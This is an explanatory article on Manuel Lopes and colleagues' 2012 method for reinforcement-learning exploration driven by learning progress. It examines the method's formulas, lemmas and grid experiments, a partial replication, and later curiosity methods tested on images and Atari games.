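# Manuel Lopes on intrinsic motivation and exploration driven by learning progress

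## Background: how a learning agent decides what to try next

Manuel Lopes is a researcher in machine learning and robotics. In *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang et al., 2012), he and three co-authors argued that a learning agent should explore where its predictions are measurably improving, not simply where it has little data. A program that learns to sort a fixed collection of photographs doesn't have to choose what to explore, but an agent that gathers its own data does. A robot in a kitchen, for example, must choose constantly, because while it explores one part of the kitchen it learns nothing about the rest.

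### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. Suppose a delivery robot works on a floor with ten rooms. Its state is the room it is in. It has five actions: move north, south, east or west, or stay put. One room has a charger, and reaching it brings a reward of 1. A state together with an action is a state-action pair, so this floor has 50 pairs.

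Doors stick and wheels slip, so going east from room 3 usually leads to room 4 but sometimes leaves the robot where it was. The robot does not know the true probabilities, so it uses a transition model, which estimates how likely each next state is after a given state-action pair. If it has gone east from room 3 twenty times and reached room 4 sixteen times, the simplest estimate of the probability of getting through is 0.8. This setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

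Given a model, the robot can compute a policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) that collects as much reward as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

An agent that always follows the best policy under its current model may never improve that model. Suppose the robot has found a slow route to the charger but has never opened the north door of room 2, which leads to a short cut. If it keeps following its plan, it will never discover the short cut. Following the current plan is called exploitation, and trying the door is called exploration. The crudest way to combine them, called ε-greedy, is to take a random action now and then. If the agent lowers the share of random actions over time, it reaches the best policy. But the robot needs a long run of lucky moves to reach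 a distant room by chance, and Lopes and colleagues point out that the number of wasted steps can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

### Two rules that count visits

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, replaced luck with optimism. Their algorithm keeps a visit count c(s, a), the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and compares it with a fixed threshold m. When the agent plans, it uses this reward:

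R(s, a) if c(s, a) ≥ m, and R_max if c(s, a) < m

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward and R_max is the highest reward possible anywhere. In the original version, the agent also assumes that every unfamiliar pair leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. The robot therefore heads straight for the north door, because it expects the maximum reward behind it. Either the resulting behaviour is already close to the best available, or the robot soon gains another observation of an unfamiliar pair. The second case can happen at most 50m times, because there are 50 pairs and each becomes familiar after m observations. Programmers had used this kind of optimism as a heuristic for years before Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that it works in a polynomial number of steps.

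This sort of guarantee is usually called PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct". Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define it using a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A step is bad if the agent's policy at that step is worth less than the best policy by more than ε. The algorithm is PAC-MDP efficient if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps stays below some polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), and the computation at each step is polynomial too. The bad steps may come at any time, and the definition doesn't limit how bad they are.

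A polynomial can still be enormous. Lopes and colleagues take a problem the size of the robot's floor, with 10 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, and report that the guaranteed m is above a million. The formula that Strehl and colleagues give shows where such a number comes from. Up to a constant, m is

(S + ln(SA/δ)) × V_max² / (ε² (1 − γ)²)

where V_max is the largest total discounted reward possible, here 1/(1 − γ) = 10. A small error in one transition probability carries over into every later step of the plan. To get the value of a policy right to within 0.1, the agent therefore needs its transition probabilities right to within roughly ε(1 − γ)/V_max, which is 0.001. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so an accuracy of one in a thousand takes about a million of them. The factor in front, about 16 here, is there because the agent must estimate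 a probability for each of ten possible next rooms and be right about all 50 pairs at once. With the unspecified constant set to 1, m comes to about 16 million, and visiting every pair that often would take some 800 million moves.

A million visits would be impractical on a robot, but the figure comes from a worst-case bound, and Strehl and colleagues say such bounds can be too conservative for the problems people meet in practice. If each action can lead to only a few next states, as with a door that either opens or sticks, the factor S drops out. The number also depends partly on how tight the analysis is. The threshold in Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof, which concerns average reward, grows with the cube of the number of states, while the 2009 formula grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. An engineer can also set m to 50 and do without the proof. The million visits are therefore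 more a problem for the guarantee than for R-MAX with a hand-picked threshold. Lopes and colleagues also object that, whatever the value of m, R-MAX uses the same threshold for every pair and never adjusts it to the agent's experience, even though a door that always opens needs a handful of tries and a sticky one may need hundreds.

The other starting point of the 2012 paper is the Bayesian exploration bonus, or BEB, from Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*. A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a set of beliefs about which transition models are likely, and updates it with each observation. In principle such an agent needs no bonus at all, since it can work out how much future reward the knowledge behind a door would bring. In practice that calculation is out of reach for all but very special problems. BEB is a cheap substitute. The agent plans with the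 average model under its present beliefs and adds to the reward of each pair an exploration bonus of

β / (1 + c(s, a))

where β is a constant and the count includes imaginary visits that stand for the strength of the prior. With a prior worth nine visits the bonus starts at β/10, and after 90 real visits it is down to β/100. There is no sudden switch from "unknown" to "known".

Kolter and Ng proved that BEB, with a suitable β, comes within ε of the ideal Bayesian policy on all but a polynomial number of steps. Their proof lets the agent stop updating its beliefs about a pair once the count passes 4H³/ε, where H is the number of steps it plans ahead. For H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 40,000, far below 16 million. The two guarantees differ, however, because the ideal Bayesian policy is only as good as the prior, and Kolter and Ng also proved that BEB is not PAC-MDP. Any bonus that shrinks faster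 than one over the square root of the count can leave an agent permanently making the wrong choice. Their example is a two-armed bandit, the smallest case of a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and learns their payoffs only by trying them. One arm pays a fixed, known amount, and the other pays a random amount that is slightly higher on average. After an unlucky run, the random arm looks worse and the bonus is already too small to make up the difference, so the agent never pulls that arm again. In a suitably constructed case, the probability of this is above 15 percent.

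R-MAX and BEB both measure the agent's certainty by counting, and neither checks whether its predictions came true. That is reasonable as long as every visit improves the model about as much as the theory expects. But if someone pushes a cupboard against the door between rooms 3 and 4, the count for that pair stays high and the bonus does not return, even though the model is now wrong. A wrong prior causes a similar problem. Lopes and colleagues add the case of things the agent cannot learn *yet*. A household robot cannot learn to repair a cupboard before it can handle tools, and until then its attempts raise the count but teach it almost nothing.

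### Novelty, prediction error and learning progress

A separate line of research had studied actual predictions since the early 1990s. Its central idea is intrinsic motivation, a drive to act for the sake of learning or novelty, without an outside reward. In a machine, this drive is a reward that the agent computes for itself, and the main question is what that reward should measure.

An exploration bonus can measure novelty, prediction error, or learning progress. Novelty is how rarely the agent has been in a situation, which is what visit-count bonuses measure. Prediction error is how badly the transition model predicts the next state. The 2012 paper measures it with the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what then happened. A correct prediction made with certainty scores zero, and an outcome the model rated unlikely scores high.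 Learning progress is how much recent experience has reduced the prediction error, and the 2012 paper gives an exact formula for it, written ζ.

All three are usually high together behind an unopened door, at least after the first few tries. If room 7 contains a television that shows one of eight pictures at random whenever the robot looks at it, the best possible prediction gives each picture a probability of one eighth. The error of that prediction is ln 8, about 2.08, however long the robot watches, while the error at an ordinary door soon falls towards zero. A robot that seeks prediction error will therefore end up in front of the television and stay there, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. In real machines, the same problem may lead a robot to ram walls repeatedly at speed, because the bounce is so hard to predict.

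How a novelty-seeking robot behaves depends on what it counts. If "look at the television" is a single state-action pair, the bonus fades with repetition, though an R-MAX robot still has to look m times before it moves on. If each picture is a separate state and the screen can show millions of them, nearly every picture is new and the robot gets stuck. A robot that seeks learning progress does better in both cases, provided it can measure that progress. Its predictions improve a little as it learns that all the pictures are equally likely. Once they stop improving, the reward stops and the robot leaves, as it does with a door it has mastered.

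*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an early system of this type. A year earlier, Schmidhuber had rewarded an agent for its prediction errors. The new system, made of four neural networks, instead rewarded the agent for the expected rate at which its predictions were becoming more reliable. In an experiment with an artificial, partly random environment, it could outperform earlier systems that trained their models by methods such as random search. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), Schmidhuber compared the idea to the behaviour of babies and scientists, who lose interest in what they can already predict and in what they expect to stay unpredictable despite some effort.

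Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) brought the idea to robots in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. Their mechanism, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, pushes a robot towards situations where it makes the most learning progress. These change as the robot learns, since a mastered situation offers no more progress. According to Oudeyer's project page, *Active learning and artificial curiosity for fast lifelong learning of sensorimotor skills*, a robot running this mechanism in the Playground Experiment went through stages of increasingly complex behaviour that nobody had specified in advance.

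### Lopes between two fields

Lopes came to this work from robotics. He took his doctorate at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), part of the University of Lisbon, then worked at VTT in Finland and lectured at Plymouth University. In 2010 Inria, the French computer science research institute, recruited him, and he joined Oudeyer's Flowers team in Bordeaux, which builds robots that learn in ways modelled on child development. By December 2016 he had moved to the University of Lisbon but remained an associate of the team (Inria, 2017). He is now an Associate Professor at IST, according to the staff page of LUMLIS, the Lisbon unit of the European research network ELLIS. ELLIS's page *Manuel Lopes* lists him as a Fellow.

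While still at Plymouth, Lopes edited a journal issue on exploration in robots with Oudeyer. Their introduction, Lopes and Oudeyer (2010), *Active Learning and Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Robots*, compared curious robots with active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses what data to collect or what questions to ask. Active learning grew out of problems where answers are hard to obtain, and many of its methods pick the point where the model is most uncertain or most wrong. Lopes and Oudeyer observed that this often works very well if the learner can model its whole world within its lifetime, if every part of that world is learnable, and if the noise is the same everywhere. A robot in an ordinary house can't count on any of these conditions, and the television in room 7 is enough to violate the last two.

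They presented learning progress as an incomplete answer. A robot must spend time sampling a region to measure how interesting it is, so it faces the choice between exploring and exploiting again when it decides which regions to sample. They left open how to make that choice in large spaces. They also wrote that no single criterion is best in every situation, and they asked for formal guarantees. Two years later, the 2012 paper still described intrinsically motivated exploration as lacking guarantees on the number of bad steps. R-MAX had such a guarantee but did not account for the agent's actual errors. Lopes and his co-authors tried to achieve both by keeping the structure of R-MAX and BEB and replacing the visit count with measured learning progress.

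## How the 2012 paper measures learning progress and explores with it

A visit count is a good guide to certainty only while every visit teaches the agent something. This assumption fails when the world changes, when the prior is wrong, or when the agent faces something it cannot learn. Even then, the agent can use its record of what happened after each action to check whether its predictions are improving. Lopes and colleagues therefore argue that the agent should estimate its progress from the data and explore where progress is large. They do not object to counting visits where its assumptions hold.

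The argument also assumes that recent progress predicts future progress. The agent needs to estimate how much it will learn from its next visit, but it can only measure how much it learned from past ones. The assumption seems safe for a sticky door, but less so for the household robot that cannot yet repair a cupboard. Its early attempts bring no progress, so it stops trying. The repair becomes learnable once the robot has mastered tools, but if it keeps separate statistics for each state-action pair, its estimate for the repair stays low until it happens to try again. A model that generalizes across pairs might avoid this problem. Lopes and colleagues allow for such models, but their guarantees cover only models that keep separate statistics for each pair.

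### From prediction error to progress

Take one state-action pair that the agent has tried n times, and let D be the list of next states that followed. The loss of a transition model T̂ on these data is the average negative log-likelihood:

L(T̂; D) = −(1/n) Σ ln T̂(s′ | s, a), summed over the next states s′ in D

The obvious plan is to call a pair "known" once its loss falls below some threshold. It fails because the expected loss on a new observation has two parts:

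expected loss = KL(T ‖ T̂) + H(T)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss caused by the difference between the agent's model T̂ and the true probabilities T. It falls to zero as the model improves. The second term is the entropy of the true probabilities, which the agent does not know and learning cannot reduce. It is 0.50 for a door that opens 80 percent of the time and 2.08 for the television. With a threshold of 0.6, the agent would watch the television forever. With a threshold of 2.2, it would treat every door as learned without testing it, since giving "opens" and "sticks" equal probability results in a loss of only 0.69.

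The *change* in the loss does not have this problem, because the entropy is the same before and after and cancels out. To measure the change fairly, the agent should not score a model on the data it was fitted to, which would flatter it. Lopes and colleagues use leave-one-out cross-validation. The agent removes one observation s′, fits the model to the rest, and records the loss ℓ(s′) on the observation it removed. It does this for every observation and takes the average:

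CV(D) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(s′)

Now let D₋ₖ be the same data without the last k observations. The estimated learning progress is

ζ̂ = CV(D₋ₖ) − CV(D)

If the last k visits improved the predictions, ζ̂ is positive. If they made no difference, it is near zero and the pair needs no more exploration. Because ζ̂ comes from limited data, the algorithms add a margin for uncertainty:

ζ = ζ̂ + α√ν, where ν = (1/n) Σ (ℓ(s′) − CV(D))²

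Here α is a constant that sets how cautious the agent is, and ν is the variance of the individual leave-one-out losses.

### Two algorithms

ζ-R-MAX is R-MAX with the count taken out. When it plans, it uses the reward

R(s, a) if ζ(s, a) < m, and R_max otherwise

The threshold m is now an amount of progress instead of a number of visits. The same value of m can therefore require many visits to one state-action pair and few to another, and Lopes and colleagues suggest that the method can be seen as adjusting R-MAX's threshold during learning. A known pair can also become unknown again, which can't happen in R-MAX because visit counts only increase.

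ζ-EB makes the same replacement in BEB. The agent adds to the ordinary reward a bonus of

β / (1 + 1/√ζ(s, a))

The square root makes sense if ζ falls roughly as c/n² for some constant c. Then 1/√ζ is n/√c, and the bonus becomes β/(1 + n/√c), which is BEB's bonus with a rescaled count. ζ-EB should therefore behave much like BEB in an ordinary, unchanging world.

### A fair coin and a predictable action

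Lopes and colleagues give no worked example, but their formulas can be calculated by hand. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, A and B, and the agent estimates their probabilities by adding one to each count, so neither estimate is ever zero. Suppose also that k is 10, as in the paper's experiments. The two actions to compare are a fair coin, which has so far come up A exactly half the time, and an action that always gives A.

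With one A left out, the first 20 tosses of the coin contain nine As and ten Bs. After adding one to each count, the model gives A a probability of 10/21, for a loss of ln 2.1, or 0.742. The same calculation after the first ten tosses gives a probability of 5/11 and a loss of 0.788, so the loss falls by 0.047 between the two points. For the predictable action, the loss falls from 0.095 to 0.049, also a difference of 0.047.

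| Visits | Loss, fair coin | Loss, predictable action | ζ̂ for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.742 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 50 | 0.713 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The match is exact because, with this way of counting, the leave-one-out loss equals the entropy of the observed frequencies plus ln(1 + 1/n). The entropy is ln 2 for the coin and zero for the predictable action, but it cancels in the difference, leaving approximately k/n² for both. ζ̂ therefore falls at the same rate for both, so an agent that follows it avoids the noisy-TV problem, at least when the data are tidy.

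Real data are noisier. For the door that opens 80 percent of the time, average progress after 100 visits is about 0.0005, but chance typically moves ζ̂ by about 0.018 in either direction. Nearly half the time ζ̂ is negative even though the door hasn't changed, because a few extra failures among the last ten tries make the data look less predictable. Some allowance for noise is therefore necessary.

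### When the world changes

Suppose an action produces outcome A the first 20 times the agent tries it and outcome B the next ten, because a cupboard now blocks the door. The agent's model is now badly wrong. Lopes and colleagues designed their measure for cases like this.

The cross-validated loss was 0.05 on the first 20 visits and is 0.67 on all 30, so ζ̂ is −0.62. In ζ-R-MAX, a negative ζ is below any positive threshold, so the agent marks the pair as known just when it should explore it again. In ζ-EB, the bonus is undefined because it contains the square root of a negative number. The margin may not help, since √ν is 0.33 here and ζ stays negative unless α is above 1.9. After ten more Bs, the two outcomes have equal counts and equal loss, so the margin is zero and ζ is −0.05 for any α.

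The paper also gives an approximation to ζ̂, which it treats as roughly equal to the cross-validated difference:

L(T̂₋ₖ; D) − L(T̂; D)

Here T̂₋ₖ is the model fitted without the last k observations, and each model is tested on *all* the data. After the change this comes to +0.42, because the old model did very well on the old data, which is all that CV(D₋ₖ) measures, but does very badly on the ten Bs. The difference between the two versions is easy to miss in a stationary world, where they have about the same average, but after a change they have opposite signs.

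The approximation looks like the better definition. With plain frequencies it can never be negative, because the model fitted to all the data is the one that fits them best. Adding one to each count weakens this guarantee only slightly. The approximation also matches the paper's verbal description of how much the last k experiences improve the model "as evaluated over the complete data".

Another repair is to take the absolute value, so that getting worse counts as much as getting better. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, make the general case for it. They were replying to a review of curiosity research that defined learning progress as the fall in prediction errors over time. *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (2013) gives a formula of this kind, which it credits to Kaplan and Oudeyer:

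LP = e(t) − e(t+1)

where e(t) is the mean prediction error over a sliding window of recent steps. If errors rise, LP is negative and the agent stays away. Chartouny and colleagues object that a learner ought to explore *more* when its errors rise, either because the task has changed or because it has begun to forget how to do it.

Chartouny and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from people. In an experiment by Collins and Koechlin, exploratory responses rose from 5 percent in a stable environment to 40 percent three or four trials after the task changed, then slowly fell back to 5 percent. Stahl and Feigenson found that infants explore an object more, and learn more about it, after it has surprised them. Both results show that surprise prompts exploration, but people who simply sought prediction error would behave the same way. A more telling study, by Sayalı and colleagues, gave people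 sums of varying difficulty. Absolute learning progress explained their behaviour and changes in pupil size significantly better than signed learning progress did. However, the study used only one task, and Chartouny and colleagues say that there is no canonical formula and call for experiments that compare the candidates directly.

The sliding-window formula has another weakness. According to *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents*, an agent that can reach both an easy and a hard situation will alternate between them so that its error rises and then drops each time. ζ avoids this problem because it compares a state-action pair only with its own past, so moving from the television to a familiar door does not count as progress.

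Taking the absolute value of ζ̂ would make the 2012 algorithms work after the cupboard moves, since |−0.62| is large. The paper's second and third lemmas already put absolute-value bars around ζ̂, although its definition of ζ has none. But noise would then count as progress too. For the 80 percent door after 100 visits, the average of |ζ̂| is about 0.015, nearly thirty times the average of ζ̂.

### What the four lemmas establish

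Lopes and colleagues describe their theory as a "sanity check". They use it to test whether the new algorithms keep the old guarantees in the standard setting, where the number of states and actions is finite and the world never changes. The argument uses four lemmas.

Lemma 1 states that the average of ζ̂ over random data shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² for a learner that estimates probabilities from counts, as in the coin example. The coin calculation agrees with this bound, and the proof is in the paper's supplement.

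Lemma 2 states the converse, that the model is close to the truth if average progress is small enough. Lopes and colleagues only sketch the proof. They rely on estimated frequencies approaching a normal distribution around the true probabilities as n goes to infinity, and they treat ζ̂ as a difference between two such estimates, although it is a difference between two losses. The claim is still plausible, because in a stationary world average progress depends mostly on n, so a small average means many visits, which usually produce a good model. But the lemma is worded more strongly than this argument supports, and the sketch gives no rate, which a polynomial bound would need.

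The agent observes only its own ζ̂, not the average. By Lemma 3, for a suitable α, if |ζ̂| + α√ν is below a threshold, then with high probability the average is below it too. The short proof assumes that ζ̂ is normally distributed, which is true at best in the limit of many visits. For one-sided 95 percent confidence, α is about 1.64.

The assumption can fail early on. A door that sticks one time in twenty has a 36 percent chance of opening twenty times in a row. If it does, all the leave-one-out losses are identical and ν is zero, as with a door that never sticks. The margin then vanishes even though the agent has good reason to be unsure.

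According to Lemma 4, some threshold m makes ζ-R-MAX PAC-MDP efficient. In the short proof, small measured progress implies small average progress, which implies an accurate model, and the rest follows "from the standard conditions of R-MAX". But Strehl and colleagues require three conditions: the agent's value estimates must be optimistic, its model must be accurate for the pairs that count as known, and there must be a limit on how often it updates its values or visits an unknown pair. The proof of Lemma 4 addresses only accuracy. Optimism is doubtful if the agent plans with its learned transitions for unknown pairs, because its model might then predict one step of R_max followed by a dead end. The limit on visits is even more doubtful, because of the margin.

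### A margin that does not shrink

ν is the variance of single losses, and single losses do not become more alike as data accumulate. At the 80 percent door, a well-trained model scores 0.22 each time the door opens and 1.61 each time it sticks. That gap is a fact about the door. So √ν tends to 0.55 instead of zero, and with α at 1.64, ζ never settles below about 0.91. A fair coin has no such gap, since both outcomes cost 0.69, and neither does a television with equally likely pictures. By the formula as printed, the robot will tire of the television but never of the sticky door.

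This undoes the guarantee for any low threshold. If m is below 0.91, ζ-R-MAX assigns the door the maximum reward forever, and if pursuing that reward is a mistake, the agent can repeat it without limit. A high threshold is no better. For every two-outcome pair to become known eventually, m would have to be about 1.1, because odds of roughly 92 to 8 produce an even larger margin. At that threshold, the agent would declare a fair coin known almost at once, since ζ is only 0.33 after a dozen evenly split tosses. The main paper doesn't report the α or m used in its experiments, so it is hard to judge how large the problem is in practice.

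ζ-EB has no lemma of its own. Without the margin its bonus falls roughly as 1/n for the coin, which is too fast for a PAC-MDP guarantee, by the same result of Kolter and Ng that rules out BEB. With the margin, the sticky door keeps a bonus of nearly half of β permanently, so the agent goes on preferring it to a reliable door of equal worth.

The natural correction is to divide ν by n. The agent needs the uncertainty of the *average* loss, and if the individual losses are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is ν/n. Lopes and colleagues assume the losses are uncorrelated but still use ν, which is correct only if the losses are perfectly correlated. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution, but ν/n is close to correct for the sticky door.

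Dividing ν by n would let every pair become known eventually, but slowly. With a threshold of 0.001, the coin would become known after about 105 visits and the sticky door after about 830,000, close to the kind of number for which Lopes and colleagues criticized R-MAX. Even ν/n is larger than necessary here, because CV(D₋ₖ) and CV(D) share all but ten of their observations, so most of the noise cancels when the agent subtracts one from the other. A margin matched to the remaining noise would shrink as 1/n and reduce the door's count to roughly 2,900 visits.

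That would still leave the proof incomplete. In the version of R-MAX that Strehl and colleagues analyse, the agent uses only the first m observations of each state-action pair and then freezes its estimate, which caps the number of updates. ζ-R-MAX never freezes its estimates. Freezing them would make the theorem easier to satisfy, but the agent could no longer detect later changes in its environment, such as a moved cupboard.

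## Experiments, an attempted replication and later tests

The proofs don't show how well the two algorithms work in practice. Lopes and colleagues tested them in one small simulated world, a grid of 25 cells with five actions (up, down, left, right and stop). The goal cell gives a reward of 1, and several dark cells each give a penalty of 0.1. Actions have less predictable effects in the light cells, so the best route to the goal avoids them even though it is longer. The agent has to learn how unreliable the shortcut is before it can plan well. It returns to the start every 30 steps. Each result is an average over 20 runs, and k, the number of recent visits that ζ̂ covers, is 10.

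To score an agent, Lopes and colleagues take the model it has learned so far, compute the best policy for that model, and compare the reward this policy would earn in the true world with the most that any policy could earn. The score leaves out any reward the agent loses while exploring. An agent that never stops returning to a sticky door could still score perfectly, as long as it has learned the rest of the grid. The experiments therefore test how good the learned model is, not PAC-MDP efficiency, which limits the number of bad steps the agent actually takes.

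### Three experiments on a grid

In the first experiment, the older algorithms are given information in advance. BEB starts with the correct prior, and R-MAX has a suitable threshold for each cell, higher where there is more noise. ζ-R-MAX and ζ-EB reach the best policy without this information, in only moderately more steps. The ε-greedy agent also starts without it and does not find the best policy in a reasonable time.

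A close second is a good result under these conditions. But ζ-R-MAX needs its own threshold, ζ-EB needs a β, and both need an α, so the choice of these values may have relied on some knowledge of the grid.

The second experiment gives R-MAX and BEB wrong assumptions. In each run, Lopes and colleagues draw a starting assumption at random from the range between the smallest and largest values of the true prior, and convert it into visit counts for R-MAX. Both algorithms fail to reach the best policy. They spend too much time in cells they have already learned and too little time in cells that need more visits. The new algorithms don't use these assumptions and succeed as before.

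This shows the effect of a wrong assumption about the noise, which differs from the effect of knowing nothing about it. An engineer who knows nothing about the noise can give R-MAX one high threshold for every cell. Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that R-MAX would then take longer to learn, but they report no run of that version. That run would have been the most useful comparison, because it would have shown how much time ζ-R-MAX saves a cautious user.

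In the third experiment, Lopes and colleagues permute the transition probabilities of a randomly chosen cell on the best route after 900 steps. R-MAX and BEB, even with correct assumptions about the original grid, can't adapt because their counts still mark the cell as familiar. ζ-R-MAX and ζ-EB detect the change and explore again.

That success is hard to reconcile with the printed formula, under which ζ̂ turns negative after such a change and ζ-R-MAX treats the pair as known. Perhaps the program used the paper's approximation to ζ̂, which rises instead. The choice of cell may also have helped, because it lay on the agent's usual route and the agent kept gathering data there regardless of the bonus. In the earlier cupboard example, the printed ζ̂ is positive again by the fiftieth visit, when the new outcome has occurred 30 times and the old one 20. A change in a cell that the agent had stopped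 visiting would have been a harder test.

### A partial replication

Twelve years later, Chartouny, Nadal and Khamassi tried to replicate the experiments and reported their attempt in *[∼Re] Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (2024). They reproduced the results only in part, because the original protocol lacked information they needed. They tried several interpretations of the text and optimized the parameters for each one, to have the best chance of reproducing the original figures. Their journal, ReScience C, uses the prefix "Re" for a replication and "¬Re" for a failed one, so the "∼Re" in this title fits a partial replication.

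The replicators tuned the parameters of each version, so poor parameters probably do not explain the results they failed to reproduce. Because of this tuning, the results they did reproduce are little evidence of how well the algorithms would perform with parameters chosen in advance. The main 2012 paper does not report α, β, m or the discount factor, so its curves are weaker evidence than they look.

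The description of the noise is also puzzling. Lopes and colleagues draw the transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating a random set of probabilities, with a parameter of 0.1 for the noisy cells and 1.0 for all others. But a small parameter normally makes outcomes *more* predictable, because one outcome tends to take most of the probability. If an action can lead to five cells, two tries of it end in the same cell 73 percent of the time on average with a parameter of 0.1, and 33 percent with 1.0. If it can lead to any of the 25 cells, the figures are 31 and 8 percent.

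Lopes and colleagues also rearrange the probabilities so that "up" most often leads up, but this doesn't change how spread out they are. If the printed values are correct, the cells described as noisy are the reliable ones, and with five possible outcomes, an agent in an ordinary cell would get the intended one only 46 percent of the time. The two values may have been swapped in the text. Anyone rebuilding the grid has to choose between following the printed values and following the description, which affects both the best route and the right thresholds for R-MAX.

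In their replication, Chartouny and colleagues also cite the third experiment in support of taking absolute values, a correction that the printed ζ̂ seems to need.

Even with that repair, the agent would still learn from all its old data. If it averages over every visit, it must make as many visits after a change as before to give the new behaviour half the weight. *Multi-model reinforcement learning with online retrospective change-point detection* (Chartouny, Khamassi and Girard, 2025) describes a later method that drops this averaging. Its agent detects a change in a single state-action pair, creates a new model, and revises its models according to when it estimates the change happened.

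### From grids to images

An agent with five actions on a grid of 25 cells can keep a separate record for each of the 125 state-action pairs. But a robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so it has no repeated visits to compare. Leave-one-out cross-validation is also impractical with a large neural network, because the agent would have to retrain the network once for every observation.

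Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, tested learning progress as a reward in a simulated 3D room. Their agent stands in the middle and can only turn its head. Each quarter of the room contains a different kind of behaviour, such as a ball that stays still, one that moves back and forth, one that moves at random, or a pair in which one chases the other. The agent sees at most one of these at a time, so it has to divide its attention. With this reward, it attended to behaviour that was complex but learnable, and it learned to predict the room significantly better than agents that sought novelty or disagreement among several models. However, the room suits the method, because it places purely random behaviour beside behaviour worth learning.

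Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, went on to mazes and video games with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses two neural networks. The first, the dynamics model, predicts the next image from the current image and action. Its error ε is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the predicted and the actual image. The second, the error model g, learns how large an error the *previous* version of the dynamics model would be expected to make in the same situation. The agent's intrinsic reward is

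g(o, a) − ε

where o is the current image and a is the action. If the dynamics model predicts better than its previous version would have done, the reward is positive. In front of the television, old and new versions do equally badly, so the reward averages about zero. The agent computes ε before it trains on the new image, so each prediction is tested on fresh data and cross-validation is unnecessary. Both networks update after a fixed number of steps, and the reward stays at zero until the agent has stored enough past errors to train the error model.

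Because ε is a logarithm, the reward depends on proportions. Halving the error earns about 0.69 whether the error was large or tiny.

Hou and colleagues relate this reward to information gain, which measures how much new data change the agent's beliefs about which model is right. They prove that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant c, and that, under certain conditions, one is zero exactly when the other is. They conclude that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the bound doesn't establish that. With c = 1, it allows a reward of 5 for a gain of 1 and a reward of 3 for a gain of 2, so a larger gain can come with a smaller reward.

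The program also differs from the theorem, which averages the earlier error over all the models the agent considered possible beforehand. The program's error model averages the past errors of a single network. Hou and colleagues also prove that comparing the new model with one particular earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information, which is their argument for using an error model. The theory makes the reward reasonable, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the experiments.

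The first of these uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. An image of a 0 is always followed by the same image, while an image of a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward fell to zero for both transitions after about 150 training steps. AMA, a rival method that estimates the unavoidable noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and gave the two transitions different rewards until then. EDT, which rewards images unlike those the agent has recently seen, kept giving the random digits a higher reward.

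The second experiment measured exploration alone, in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Averaged over ten runs, LPM reached 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method. Hou and colleagues write that it also came first in the maze without noise, but their figure caption lists EDT first there, with 1,276.1 places. The caption is probably right, because the average they report for LPM over the three mazes, 1,347.6, implies about 1,269 in the noise-free one. The difference from EDT is tiny and doesn't affect the claim about noise. More surprisingly, LPM visited 13 percent more places with a noisy wall than without one, which may mean that chance still has a large effect on averages of ten runs.

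In the third experiment, the agents played three Atari games, each with and without the random photographs as noise. LPM had the best score in four of the six conditions. With noise, its score fell by 3.9 percent in *Space Invaders* and 4.7 percent in *Up'n Down*, and rose by 0.3 percent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME, a competing method that rewards distance between successive states, had the best score in *Space Invaders* without noise, but its score fell to zero with noise.

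These results support the older claim that an agent rewarded for progress wastes less time on noise, and they extend it to inputs far larger than a 25-cell grid. They don't test the other half of the 2012 argument, because none of these worlds changes its rules during a run. LPM might do badly if the rules did change, because a sudden rise in error makes its reward negative, just as it makes ζ̂ negative.

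Hou and colleagues also compare LPM only with methods based on prediction error, uncertainty or novelty, so their experiments don't show whether it improves on earlier measures of learning progress. Their reference list omits both the 2012 paper and the work of Kim and colleagues. They say they took the idea from a psychology experiment, which Oudeyer, one of Lopes's co-authors in 2012, helped run.

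### Do people follow learning progress?

The first studies of adults found no sign that learning progress drives exploration. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb in which people chose freely among 64 games of varying difficulty. The progress players reported was unrelated to what they chose next. They tended to move from easier to harder games and to prefer new ones. But people may be poor judges of their own progress, so this is weak evidence against the idea.

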